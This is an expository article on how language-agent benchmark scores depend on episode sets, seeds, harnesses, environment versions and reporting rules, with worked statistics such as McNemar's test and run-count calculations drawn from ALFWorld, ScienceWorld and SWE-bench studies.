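# Reporting protocols for language-agent comparisons: fixed episode sets, seed windows and held-out task splits

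## What produces an agent's score

A language agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly picks an action and receives a description of the result, until the task is finished or a limit stops it. Such agents repair software, shop on websites, handle customer requests and play text games. Researchers compare them by running them on the same tasks and publishing the percentage each one completes. A reporting protocol records the choices behind that percentage: the tasks, the number of attempts, the software version and the definition of success. Those choices can change a score by more than the improvement a paper sets out to show.

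### One episode, from reset to end

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a household game that an agent can play entirely in text, and researchers were still using it to compare agents in late 2026. An episode might go as follows.

Each episode starts with a reset, in which the game software loads a particular kitchen, puts the objects in their places and sends the agent a written goal, such as "put a hot mug in cabinet", and a list of everything in the room that it can go to. The agent replies with commands. It goes to cabinet 1, opens it and finds it empty. It then goes to the countertop, takes a mug, goes to the microwave, heats the mug, returns to the cabinet and puts the mug inside. The software compares the state of the room with the goal and records a success after eight commands. If the agent had tried to take "cup 1" in a kitchen that holds only "mug 1", the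 software would have replied "Nothing happens" and still counted the step. An agent that keeps repeating such a mistake reaches the step limit, often 50 commands, and fails the episode.

A task is a goal with a test of whether the agent has reached it. ALFWorld has six types of task, including heating an object and putting it away. A task instance is one fully specified case of a task, with a particular mug, kitchen and starting arrangement, for example. The environment is the software that keeps track of the room, carries out commands and returns observations. An episode is one attempt by an agent at a task instance, from the first observation to the end. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial", and many papers call it a "rollout". A benchmark is a published collection of task instances together with the environment and the success test. ALFWorld has 3,553 task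 instances for training and 274 for evaluation, of which 140 take place in rooms that also occur in training and 134 in rooms that do not.

A language model only turns text into more text, so other code has to write its instructions, decide how much of the history goes into each prompt, extract a command from the reply, try again when the command fails, and end the episode. This code is called the harness, or in many papers the scaffold. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Even the first ALFWorld agent, a small network that predates today's language agents, depended on such code. When one of its commands failed, the code tried up to five alternative wordings until one succeeded. When Shridhar and colleagues switched this routine off and left the trained network unchanged, success in familiar rooms dropped from 40% to 19%.

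### Three kinds of seed

Computers make random choices with a generator, and a starting number called the seed determines all of its output. Papers on agents use "seed" to mean three different things.

An environment seed fixes the choices used to build a task instance. *TextWorld* (2018) describes the engine on which ALFWorld runs, which can generate new games from settings such as the number of rooms, number of objects and quest length. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) used TextWorld's cooking-game generator in *Dynamic Mixed-Precision Routing for Efficient Multi-step LLM Interaction*. They assigned odd seeds a two-ingredient recipe spread over six rooms and even seeds a three-ingredient recipe in a single kitchen. Each seed then determined the map, objects and recipe. They trained on seeds 1001 to 1600 and tested on seeds 1 to 100.

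A sampling seed is meant to make the choices in the model's text generation repeatable. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software either takes the most likely one or draws one at random. *Parametric Skills* (2026) sets this seed to 42 for its ALFWorld runs. It also sets the temperature, which controls how random the draw is, to zero, so the software always takes the most likely piece and the seed has no effect.

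A training seed fixes random choices while an agent is learning, such as a network's initial values or the order of the training examples. Shridhar and colleagues trained with eight seeds, and each seed produced a different agent.

"Three seeds", without explanation, could therefore mean three sets of games, three repetitions with one finished agent, or three separately trained agents. *EVOKE* (2026) uses the term in two of these senses. It evaluates each trained model with three seeds, takes the median, and then averages these medians over training seeds.

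### Development, validation and test data

Agent builders need tasks for three purposes, and using the same tasks for more than one purpose causes problems. Builders use development data to train the agent, or to study its failures before rewriting a prompt. They use validation data to choose among finished candidates, and test data to score the chosen agent, which they don't change afterward.

Validation and test tasks are kept separate because picking the version with the best score selects partly for luck. If ten equally good versions of an agent each have a 60% chance of completing any given task, and each is run once on 30 tasks, the highest scorer will complete about 22 on average, or 73%. On a new set of tasks, that version will fall back to about 60%, because it is no better than the others.

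*EnactOpt* (Feng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically rewrites an agent's harness. The system ran an agent on 30 ALFWorld training games and had a language model propose revisions to the harness from summaries of those runs. It then compared the candidate harnesses on 30 validation games and ran only the best one on the 274 evaluation games.

A data set's name is a poor guide to its role. ALFWorld's two evaluation sets are officially "validation" sets, and their file names begin with "valid", but later papers routinely use them for final scores. Shridhar and colleagues did use them for validation. For their main results, they picked whichever of eight trained agents did best on the held-out text games for each type of task, separately for familiar and unfamiliar rooms. The text-game scores in those results are probably a little high, because they come from the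 same games used to select the agents.

### The five parts of a score

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two reports that gave nominally the same model different scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The scores differed by about ten percentage points. One report used the benchmark's official harness and the other used a custom one, and the official harness had changed in the meantime. After an afternoon of reading, the researchers still could not tell which score to cite.

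Cases like this are easier to sort out with the score written as a function of what went into it:

S = R(A, E, n, V)

Here A is the agent, which consists of a model and a harness. E is the episode set, the list of task instances. The agent attempts each instance n times, and V is the version of the environment. R is the reporting rule, which *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) defines as the procedure that turns episode records into a published score. In the simplest case, R is an average, the number of successful episodes divided by the number of instances times n.

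An invented benchmark of 100 games shows how each part matters. In 60 games the agent fetches an object, and in the other 40 it must also heat the object. One paper reports the share of games a model completes when run once on each game in version 1.0. A second paper reports results for the "same" model on the "same" benchmark, with one thing changed.

| What the second paper changes | How | Games completed | Score |
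|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 48 fetching, 16 heating | 64% |
| Agent | The harness shows the model the whole history instead of the last two turns | 54 fetching, 26 heating | 80% |
| Episode set | Only the fetching games | 48 of 60 | 80% |
| Number of runs | Five runs, with 64, 59, 61, 57 and 64 completed | 305 of 500 | 61% |
| Environment version | Version 1.1 repairs a fault that made eight heating games unwinnable | 48 fetching, 21 heating | 69% |
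| Reporting rule | The average of the two types' success rates, 80% and 40% | 48 fetching, 16 heating | 60% |

A score of 80% appears twice, once because the agent improved and once because the hard games are missing. A reader who has only the score cannot tell which happened. Another agent that scores 66% would rank above or below this one depending on which row the author picked.

Changing the harness can greatly change an agent's score even when the model stays the same. Feng and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini on ALFWorld's 274 evaluation games with three harnesses. It completed 141 games (51%) with the benchmark's official pipeline, 181 (66%) with the first harness they built, and 254 (93%) with an automatically revised version of that harness. Among other changes, the revised harness let the model see the last 50 turns instead of the last two. The 113-game gap between the official pipeline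 and the revised harness is far too large to be luck, though the revision also drew on 60 other games from the same benchmark.

Changing the harness can also reverse a ranking. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran several benchmarks under one common harness and compared the results with the scores originally reported for those benchmarks. On a set of retail customer-service tasks, GPT-4o had originally scored 61% and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo 20%. Under the common harness, GPT-4o scored 29% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 56%. The paper's analysis of the logs suggests that GPT-3.5-Turbo more often issued short commands that the software could execute directly. The harness may not explain the whole reversal, because the paper compared new runs with published figures.

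The other parts vary as much among papers that report success on ALFWorld. The episode set in *My FAULT* (2026) is the 134 games in unfamiliar rooms, while *Parametric Skills* pools all 274. The overall figure in *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) covers 395, because it adds 121 training games on which another model had failed all ten attempts. *Parametric Skills* runs each game once, and *My FAULT* runs each three times. The step limit, which belongs to the harness, is 50 in some of these papers and 30 in others. Li and colleagues measured an average of 22 steps per ALFWorld episode for a small model with a limit of 50, so a limit of 30 probably cuts off some attempts that would have succeeded. The reporting rule in *ECOS* (2026) gives each of the six task types equal weight, while the rule in *Parametric Skills* gives each game equal weight.

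The environment version is the easiest part to overlook. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) names the release it used, ALFWorld v0.3.2, and evaluates on the standard 134 games. Yet it counts 24 games that involve examining an object under a lamp and 13 that involve two objects, where Shridhar and colleagues count 18 and 17, though the totals agree. The release may differ, the paper may sort the games differently, or a table may contain a mistake. A list of game IDs would settle the question. The problem is worse on the live web because pages change between runs. For such tasks, Zhu and colleagues offer stored copies in place of live access.

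Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial, error and reward, ran into the same problem in the late 2010s. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The difference between the two averages was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), even though the algorithm was the same. Three published implementations of that algorithm, with the same settings, ended with average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer. Language agents' scores vary for the same reasons, and they also depend on the harness.

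### Better on these episodes, or better on new ones

Someone comparing two agents may want to know which did better on a particular list of episodes, or which would do better on new episodes of the same kind. These questions are easy to confuse because the same percentage is usually given as the answer to both. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. If p is an agent's chance of completing a given task instance, benchmark accuracy is the average of p over the instances in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is the average of p over the wider population of similar instances.

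Suppose an agent completes the same 64 of 100 games every time it tries and always fails the other 36. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 64%, and further runs won't change that. But the 100 games are only a sample for estimating its generalized accuracy, which is its accuracy on new games. The standard error of that estimate is the square root of 0.64 × 0.36 / 100, or 4.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 55% to 73%. Suppose a second agent just as reliably completes 60 of the same games, including some that the first agent fails. The first agent is certainly better on these 100 games, but the order could easily reverse on another 100. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of the study, makes the same point about language models on a set of difficult science questions, where some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

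Even the wide interval is valid only if the hundred games are a fair sample of their kind and nobody adapted the agent to them. The second condition is hard to guarantee for a benchmark like ALFWorld, whose evaluation games have been in use since 2020.

Finding out which agent did better on a given list of episodes requires different episodes from finding out which would do better on new tasks. To compare agents on a list, researchers must run both on the same fixed episodes and report exactly which ones they used, so that others can run a third agent on them later. To find out which agent would do better on new tasks, they need episodes that played no part in building, tuning or choosing either agent. Publishing a list undermines this second use, because anyone can then tune an agent to it. Drawing new episodes for every paper avoids the tuning, but then agents from different papers are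 tested on different tasks.

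## Fixed episode sets and paired comparison

Researchers who score every agent on the same fixed episode set can publish the set as an episode manifest, a file that lists each episode's ID or seed and the environment version. *How Much, Then Where*, which proposes a new reinforcement learning method for training agents, comes with one manifest each for ALFWorld; WebShop, where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a written request; and ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments such as boiling water.

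### Why papers list their episodes

The simplest reason to publish a manifest, or list of the episodes used, is to let other researchers repeat the evaluation. If a paper reports only a score "on ScienceWorld", they have to guess which of several thousand task variations to run. With a manifest, they can run the same episodes and, if their score is lower, look up which episodes went differently.

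A shared list also ensures that both agents face tasks of the same difficulty. Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, ran an agent on 211 ScienceWorld episodes and reported its average score for each task type. The agent averaged 100 out of 100 on finding an animal and 21 on a task about renewable and non-renewable power sources. An agent that happened to get more animal tasks would look better than an equally good one that got fewer.

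A list published in advance also stops researchers from picking episodes after they have seen the results. The agent that Zhen and colleagues trained averaged 77.8 over all 211 episodes. Leaving out the four task types on which it did worst, which account for only 29 episodes, would raise the average to 84.6. Readers of a paper that mentioned only "182 ScienceWorld episodes" would not know what was missing. The full set of 211 covers only 24 of ScienceWorld's 30 task types, but the results table lists all 24, so readers can see which six were left out.

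### What pairing adds

Running both agents on the same episodes also allows a more sensitive statistical test. Suppose agent A solves 90 of ALFWorld's 134 games in unfamiliar rooms (67%) and agent B solves 80 (60%). The usual test for comparing two percentages treats the agents as if each had played a separate random sample of games. It gives a p-value of about 0.20, which means two equally good agents would be at least this far apart about one time in five. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −4 to 19 percentage points.

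That test allows for the possibility that A simply drew easier games. But A and B played the same games, so this can't have happened. The results can be matched game by game:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 75 | 15 |
| A fails | 5 | 39 |

Both agents solved 75 of the games and both failed 39, so these 114 games can't show which agent is better. All the evidence is in the other 20 games, of which A alone solved 15 and B alone solved 5.

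McNemar's test measures how surprising this split would be if the agents were equally good. In that case each of the 20 games would be as likely to go to A as to B, like a coin toss. Let b be the number of games that only A solves, c the number that only B solves, n their sum and m the larger of the two. The exact p-value is

p = 2 × [C(n, m) + C(n, m + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k games out of n. With 20 games there are 1,048,576 possible sequences of winners, and in 21,700 of them A wins 15 or more. That is 2.1%, and doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in B's favour gives p = 0.04. The 95% interval for A's lead shrinks to between 1 and 14 points. With separate samples, each agent would have to play about three times as many games to get an interval that narrow.

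Many papers compare the statistic (b − c)² / (b + c) with a chi-squared distribution. This approximation tends to give p-values that are too low when the counts are small. Here the statistic equals 5.0, which gives p = 0.025.

The totals of 90 and 80 don't determine the answer, because they fit many different splits:

| Only A solves | Only B solves | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
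| 15 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 36 | 26 | 0.25 |

The last row shows roughly what would happen if A's successes were independent of B's, in which case pairing gains nothing. Pairing helps when the agents tend to find the same games hard, which is common. A reader can't work out any of this from two percentages, so a paper should publish b and c, or preferably the result of every episode under its ID. With the full results, someone who tests a third agent years later can pair it with both of the others.

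### McNemar's test in a 2026 paper

*How Much, Then Where* applies the test to one agent trained with its new method and one trained with the main competing method. Of the 134 ALFWorld games, the first agent solved seven that the second did not, and the second solved two that the first did not. The paper reports a p-value of 0.034, but a plain exact test on these counts gives 0.18.

The difference arises because the paper runs the test within each of ALFWorld's six task types and then combines the results, instead of using the plain test. It does this because its headline score gives each type equal weight. Readers can't recompute the 0.034 because the paper doesn't break down the totals of seven and two by type. Nine games are weak evidence under any method. The paper calls these tests descriptive, since they concern a single pair of trained agents, and relies more on the fact that the new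 method came out ahead with all three training seeds on all three benchmarks.

Paired counts also let readers check a paper's arithmetic, because b − c must equal the difference between the two agents' totals. On WebShop, the same two agents completed 82.9% and 80.5% of 1,000 requests, a difference of 24, but the paper's paired counts are 31 and 14, a difference of 17. Either one of the figures is wrong or they come from different runs, and readers could tell which from a file of per-episode results.

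### One benchmark name, several sets of episodes

Pairing is possible only if the two agents played the same episodes, and using the same benchmark doesn't guarantee that. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, and Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, also trained agents on ScienceWorld. These two papers and the two above each used a different test set.

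| Benchmark | Work | Episodes | How the work chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | Liu and colleagues | 149 | Official test variations, at most five for each task type |
| ScienceWorld | Zhen and colleagues | 211 | Between 4 and 10 for each of 24 task types |
| ScienceWorld | *How Much, Then Where* | 540 | Six for each of 30 task types at each of three levels |
| ScienceWorld | Zhao and colleagues | 1,819 | The official test variations |
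| WebShop | Liu and colleagues | 500 | Not stated |
| WebShop | *How Much, Then Where* | 1,000 | Held-out requests, listed by ID |

These choices are all defensible. A cap of five per type, for example, keeps types with many variations from dominating the average. But Liu and colleagues don't say which five they used, so another team could follow the description exactly and still run different episodes.

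Scores on the same named benchmark may not be comparable across papers. *How Much, Then Where* and Zhao and colleagues both trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, a standard algorithm, as a baseline for their own methods. On ALFWorld, where both papers name the same 134 games, the baseline scored 75% in the first paper and 69% in the second. On ScienceWorld, it scored 36% and 66%. The papers also differ in their training settings and step limits, so the episodes may explain only part of that 30-point gap, and nobody can tell how much. For the same reason, the ScienceWorld scores of the two new methods, 49% and 75%, don't show which method is better.

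Even when a paper states a number of episodes, its scores may be based on a different number. Zhao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-3B, before any training, completed 10.93% of ALFWorld games. One run through 134 games could not produce that score, since 14 successes would be 10.45% and 15 would be 11.19%. But 14 successes out of 128 is 10.9375%, which becomes 10.93% if truncated rather than rounded. All six scores the paper gives for untrained models, three on each benchmark, correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 128.

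Each training step in the paper also used 128 episodes, so the untrained scores may come from a batch of that size. If so, at least some of the paper's scores come from an unreported subset. This wouldn't overturn the main comparison, between two training methods, but a reader couldn't safely make a paired comparison between a new agent and those results.

### The 134 games of ALFWorld

ALFWorld should be the easy case, because its test sets are small and most papers run all of them. Shridhar and colleagues published the number of games of each type. The table compares their counts with those stated in *How Much, Then Where* and those implied by percentages in *EVOKE*. All three sets of counts add up to 134.

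| Task type | Training | Familiar rooms | Unfamiliar rooms | Unfamiliar, as stated in *How Much, Then Where* | Unfamiliar, as implied by three baselines in *EVOKE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object away | 790 | 35 | 24 | 22 | 23 |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 308 | 13 | 18 | 24 | 15 |
| Clean and put away | 650 | 27 | 31 | 31 | 34 |
| Heat and put away | 459 | 16 | 23 | 23 | 27 |
| Cool and put away | 533 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 22 |
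| Put two objects away | 813 | 24 | 17 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 3,553 | 140 | 134 | 134 | 134 |

The mismatch in *How Much, Then Where* is probably a counting error in its table, and the evaluation most likely used the standard games. The paper's new method solved 88.2% of the two-object games over three runs. The standard 17 games would give 51 attempts, and 45 successes would be 88.2%. The 13 games listed in the table would give 39 attempts, and the nearest possible scores would be 87.2% and 89.7%. The score for putting one object away also fits the standard count and not the one in the table. Anyone with the paper's manifest can check which games were run.

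The last column is harder to dismiss. *EVOKE* compares its training method with many others, and the scores for its own agents fit the original counts. But three of the comparison agents, all built on a small Qwen model, have scores that fit only the counts in the last column. One of them solved 73.9% of the games that involve putting an object away, which is 17 out of 23, and no number of successes out of 24 rounds to 73.9%.

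A test program that picks a game at random for each episode, without tracking which ones it has used, could produce counts like these. In 134 draws, it would run only about 85 different games and repeat some of them. Liu and colleagues rule this out by stating that they ran 140 and 134 *unique* games.

A second table in *EVOKE* has a similar problem. According to its caption, all of its ALFWorld scores come from familiar rooms. But the scores of one baseline, MemWM, fit the game counts for unfamiliar rooms in all five task types with a score (the sixth is missing). Another baseline's scores fit a set of 128 games, with eight that involve examining an object under a lamp, while the official set has 13 such games. *EVOKE* probably took these rows from earlier papers, each with its own test set.

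This matters little where the lead is large. On the 3B model, the method in *EVOKE* averages 91% and that last baseline 71%, and a different mix of games is unlikely to account for 20 points. But on the 7B model the method scores 96.0% and its closest competitor 95.2%, and a gap that small is meaningful only if both agents played the same games. *How Much, Then Where* handles borrowed scores better. It marks them with a dagger, presents them only as context, and bases its claims on the methods it ran itself under matching conditions.

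### What an episode ID has to specify

An ID is useful only if it refers to the same episode for everyone. A bare position such as "game 57" does not, because it depends on the order in which a particular computer lists the files. An incomplete name can also be ambiguous. Each ScienceWorld task type has its own numbered variations, so "variation 12" could mean any of 30 different experiments. *How Much, Then Where* identifies each ScienceWorld episode by task type, level and variation number. For WebShop, it checks that neither the request nor the product appears in the training data.

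The manifest also has to link each ID to a version of the environment, because an update can change a game without changing its name. A version number covers most such changes, but people sometimes edit files without updating it. A checksum, which is a short code computed from a file's contents, can reveal these edits because changing even one character changes the code. The manifests of *How Much, Then Where* include a standard SHA-256 checksum for each episode, so someone who downloads the benchmark later can recompute the codes and check whether anything has changed.

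Finally, a manifest should record every filter that researchers applied to produce the episode list. Shridhar and colleagues built ALFWorld from an older benchmark, ALFRED, but left out tasks that involve slicing an object or carrying things in a portable container. Later researchers have filtered the tasks again. Zhen and colleagues list 3,211 ALFWorld training tasks, so 342 of the original 3,553 were removed at some point. Filters on test episodes matter most when they depend on results. If a researcher removes the episodes that crashed, and one agent crashes more often than the other, the filter hides some of that agent's failures.

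### Drawing a smaller set in the open

Running every game several times for every version of an agent is expensive, so researchers often want to use a subset. They can select the games with a fixed calculation to show that they didn't pick the ones that suited them. Feng and colleagues used one such method, hash-ordered and stratified selection, in *EnactOpt*.

A hash function, such as the SHA-256 method mentioned above, turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. To draw 30 of the 134 ALFWorld games, a researcher could proceed as follows:

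1. Group the games by task type.
2. Give each type a share of the 30 places in proportion to its size. In the order of the table above, the shares are 5, 4, 7, 5, 5 and 4.
3. Compute the hash of each game's ID, and sort the games within each type by that number.
4. Take games from the top of each type's list until its places are full.

Dividing the places by type makes the selection stratified. Without this step, a random 30 might contain one two-object game or seven, and the score would depend on the mix. Ordering by hash makes the draw repeatable, since anyone with the 134 IDs will get the same 30. Some researchers add a word to each ID before hashing, so that different projects get different subsets. However, they could try different words until they got an easy set. They can prevent this by announcing the word before they run any agent.

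Sometimes a test ends early because money or time runs out. Suppose a researcher plans 200 paired episodes and completes 40. If the agents disagree as often as in the example with 90 and 80 successes, they will disagree on about six of the 40. McNemar's test would give a p-value below 0.05 only if one agent won all six, and a split of five to one would give 0.22. A study that small can miss a real difference, so readers need to know how many episodes were planned and how many were completed.

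Readers also need to know why the test stopped. If a researcher stops because the favoured agent has just pulled ahead, they have in effect chosen the episodes after seeing the results. Fixing the episode order beforehand helps, because if the test stops after 40 episodes, the researcher at least hasn't picked the 40 best.

### What a fixed set can't show

A led 90 to 80 on these 134 games. The p-value of 0.04 is evidence that A would also lead on other games only if the 134 are a fair sample of those games and neither agent's builders had adapted it to the 134.

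Adaptation becomes more likely the longer a list is in use, because builders keep the changes that raise their scores on it. A set also becomes less useful when agents solve nearly all of it. The best agents that Zhen and colleagues trained solved 131 of the 134 games. They published results by type for one of these agents, and its three failures were all in games with two objects. A better agent could therefore beat it on three games at most, and three wins with no losses give a p-value of 0.25 in McNemar's test. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six wins with no losses, so a single run on these 134 games can no longer show that any new agent is better than that one.

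## Seeds, repeated runs and the randomness that remains

An agent that plays the same 134 games twice will usually get different scores, even if the researcher sets every available seed. Each kind of seed fixes only part of what happens in an episode.

| Seed | What it fixes | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Environment seed | The task instance, such as the map, objects, names and amounts | Everything the agent does, and any change in the software that builds the task |
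| Sampling seed | The random numbers that pick each piece of the model's text | The probabilities that the software compares with those numbers |
| Training seed | The network's initial values, the order of the training examples and the random choices made while learning | Which tasks the finished agent gets, and how it happens to play them |

### When the same environment seed gives a different task

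An environment seed works well as long as the software stays the same. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents use expiring links and login tokens in time and without altering them. Its task templates always produce the same task instance when given the same seed.

But the same seed can produce a different task after an update to the generator. A seed starts a sequence of random numbers, which the generator uses in order. Suppose a generator picks a room with the first number, an object with the second and a hiding place with the third. An update then adds wall colours and picks the colour with the second number. The object now depends on the third number and the hiding place on the fourth, so seed 57 produces a different game. No error appears, and the results are still labelled "seed 57". A checksum of the finished task would reveal the change.

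In *MIKASA-Robo-VLA*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2026) publish seeds for a benchmark of 90 simulated robot tasks. Their evaluation code starts from seed 4242424242 and runs 50 episodes per task, so each episode of a task has the same seed in every laboratory. They warn that recreating a starting position also requires the same simulator software, assets and settings. The same actions also produce different movements in the simulator's CPU and GPU versions.

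The paper's baseline didn't follow the published protocol. It used 20 episodes per task from a different range of seeds, and it ran some tasks on the CPU version of the simulator instead of the default. Cherepanov and colleagues disclose these differences, but they didn't measure how much the simulator version affects the results. Someone who runs the published seeds and gets a different success rate can't tell whether the episodes or the simulated physics caused the difference.

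### Why temperature 0 does not make a model repeatable

Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), the same prompt can produce different text because the probabilities change slightly from run to run.

Rounding can give the same prompt slightly different probabilities on different runs. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model computes long sums for every token. Graphics processors split these sums into parts, and the split can depend on the hardware and on the batch, which is the group of requests that a server handles together. The probabilities can therefore change with how many other people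 are using the server.

Tiny rounding differences usually have no effect, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one ranks first, and from then on the model is continuing a different text.

A sampling seed has the same weakness. Suppose the software draws 0.4170 and picks the word "search" if that number is below the word's probability. If the probability is 0.4171 in one run and 0.4169 in the next, the model writes "search" only in the first run, although the seed and the random number are the same in both.

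A company may also update a hosted commercial model without changing its version name, and fixing the seed does not prevent this. Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues (2024) warn about such updates in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*, which describes software for running web agents on several benchmarks. They worried less about randomness in the model's text because they expected temperature 0 to remove most of it, but later measurements on software-repair agents contradict that expectation.

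### 60,000 attempts at the same 500 repairs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models, each with two harnesses, at temperature 0 and at the model's recommended temperature. They ran each of these 12 set-ups ten times on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 episodes. They used automated tests to check whether each repair worked. The table gives the average score over ten runs and the standard deviation between runs.

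| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

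The best and worst of the ten runs in each set-up differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature, so a paper based on a single run could have reported either figure.

The standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 in four of the six pairs and lower in none. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 makes scores noisier, but it is strong evidence that temperature 0 doesn't make them repeatable. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, also did much worse at temperature 0, losing 11 points with one harness and 15 with the other. A researcher who chooses temperature 0 for reproducibility may therefore measure a weaker agent and still get different scores from run to run.

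The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that much variation, two runs of the same agent differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time, and by more than 3 points about one time in six. A 2-point gain based on one run of each agent is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement.

Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs token by token to find where they first differed. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. Across the models they compared, the first difference came within the first 1% of the episode. Every later prompt contains that difference, so the episodes tend to diverge further.

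In one example, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a web framework, in two runs at temperature 0. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. Two runs can therefore drift far apart from an almost identical start, though the example doesn't show that the wording caused the failure, because many later choices differed too. The paper predicts that longer tasks will amplify such differences, but it doesn't test this by comparing short tasks with long ones.

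Agents with very high scores have less room to vary between runs. If an agent averages 95% on 500 tasks and its successes on different tasks are independent, its score has a standard deviation of at most about 1 point. But the best agents on such a benchmark also score closer together, so a little noise can still reverse their order.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Before running a comparison, researchers can calculate how many runs they need to detect a difference of a given size. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between the agents, each agent needs

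n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / Δ²

runs through the whole benchmark. Here z₁ depends on the significance level and is 1.96 for p < 0.05. The other constant, z₂, depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and it is 0.84 for a power of 80%. With σ = 1.5 and Δ = 2, the formula gives 2 × 2.8² × 1.5² / 2² = 8.8, so each agent needs 9 runs. Bjarnason and colleagues give the results for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their data:

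| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. On 500 tasks, going from 9 runs to 36 raises the number of episodes per agent from 4,500 to 18,000. Stricter statistical requirements also add runs. Detecting a 2-point difference takes 14 runs at p < 0.01, or 15 at p < 0.05 with 95% power.

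The entries of one run assume that the researcher already knows σ, which a single run cannot estimate. Researchers also cannot reuse σ from a benchmark of another size. With 134 tasks instead of 500, a similar agent would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, and detecting a 2-point difference would take about 33 runs.

### More runs or more tasks

All of these calculations concern benchmark accuracy, here the accuracy on those 500 repairs. Extra runs do less for an estimate of generalized accuracy.

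To see how much less, let p again be an agent's chance of completing a particular task. If p is 0.6, the agent will sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and the variance of a single outcome is p(1 − p), or 0.24. Averaging m runs divides this variance by m. The chance p also differs from task to task, and another sample of tasks could be easier or harder. For N tasks with m runs each, the variance of the score is

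- on the same tasks: E[p(1 − p)] / (mN)
- on new tasks: (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / m) / N

where E means the average over tasks and Var(p) is the variance of p between tasks. Extra runs reduce only the term that contains m. They leave Var(p) untouched, because running a task again doesn't make the sample of tasks any larger.

Take 134 games, an average success rate of 60% and a Var(p) of 0.12. Then E[p(1 − p)] is 0.6 − 0.6² − 0.12, which is also 0.12. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

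| Runs per game | Same 134 games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.0 |

Adding games, if more are available, therefore improves a forecast about new games more than repeating runs does. Five runs of 134 games take 670 episodes and give a standard error of 3.3 points for new games. One run of 670 different games also takes 670 episodes and gives a standard error of 1.9 points.

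Repeated runs help more in a comparison, because part of the difficulty cancels out when both agents play the same games. The error from sampling games then depends on how much the gap between the agents' chances varies from game to game. If the variance of that gap is 0.03, and each agent has the same run-to-run noise as above, going from one run to five cuts the standard error of the difference on new games from 4.5 to 2.4 points.

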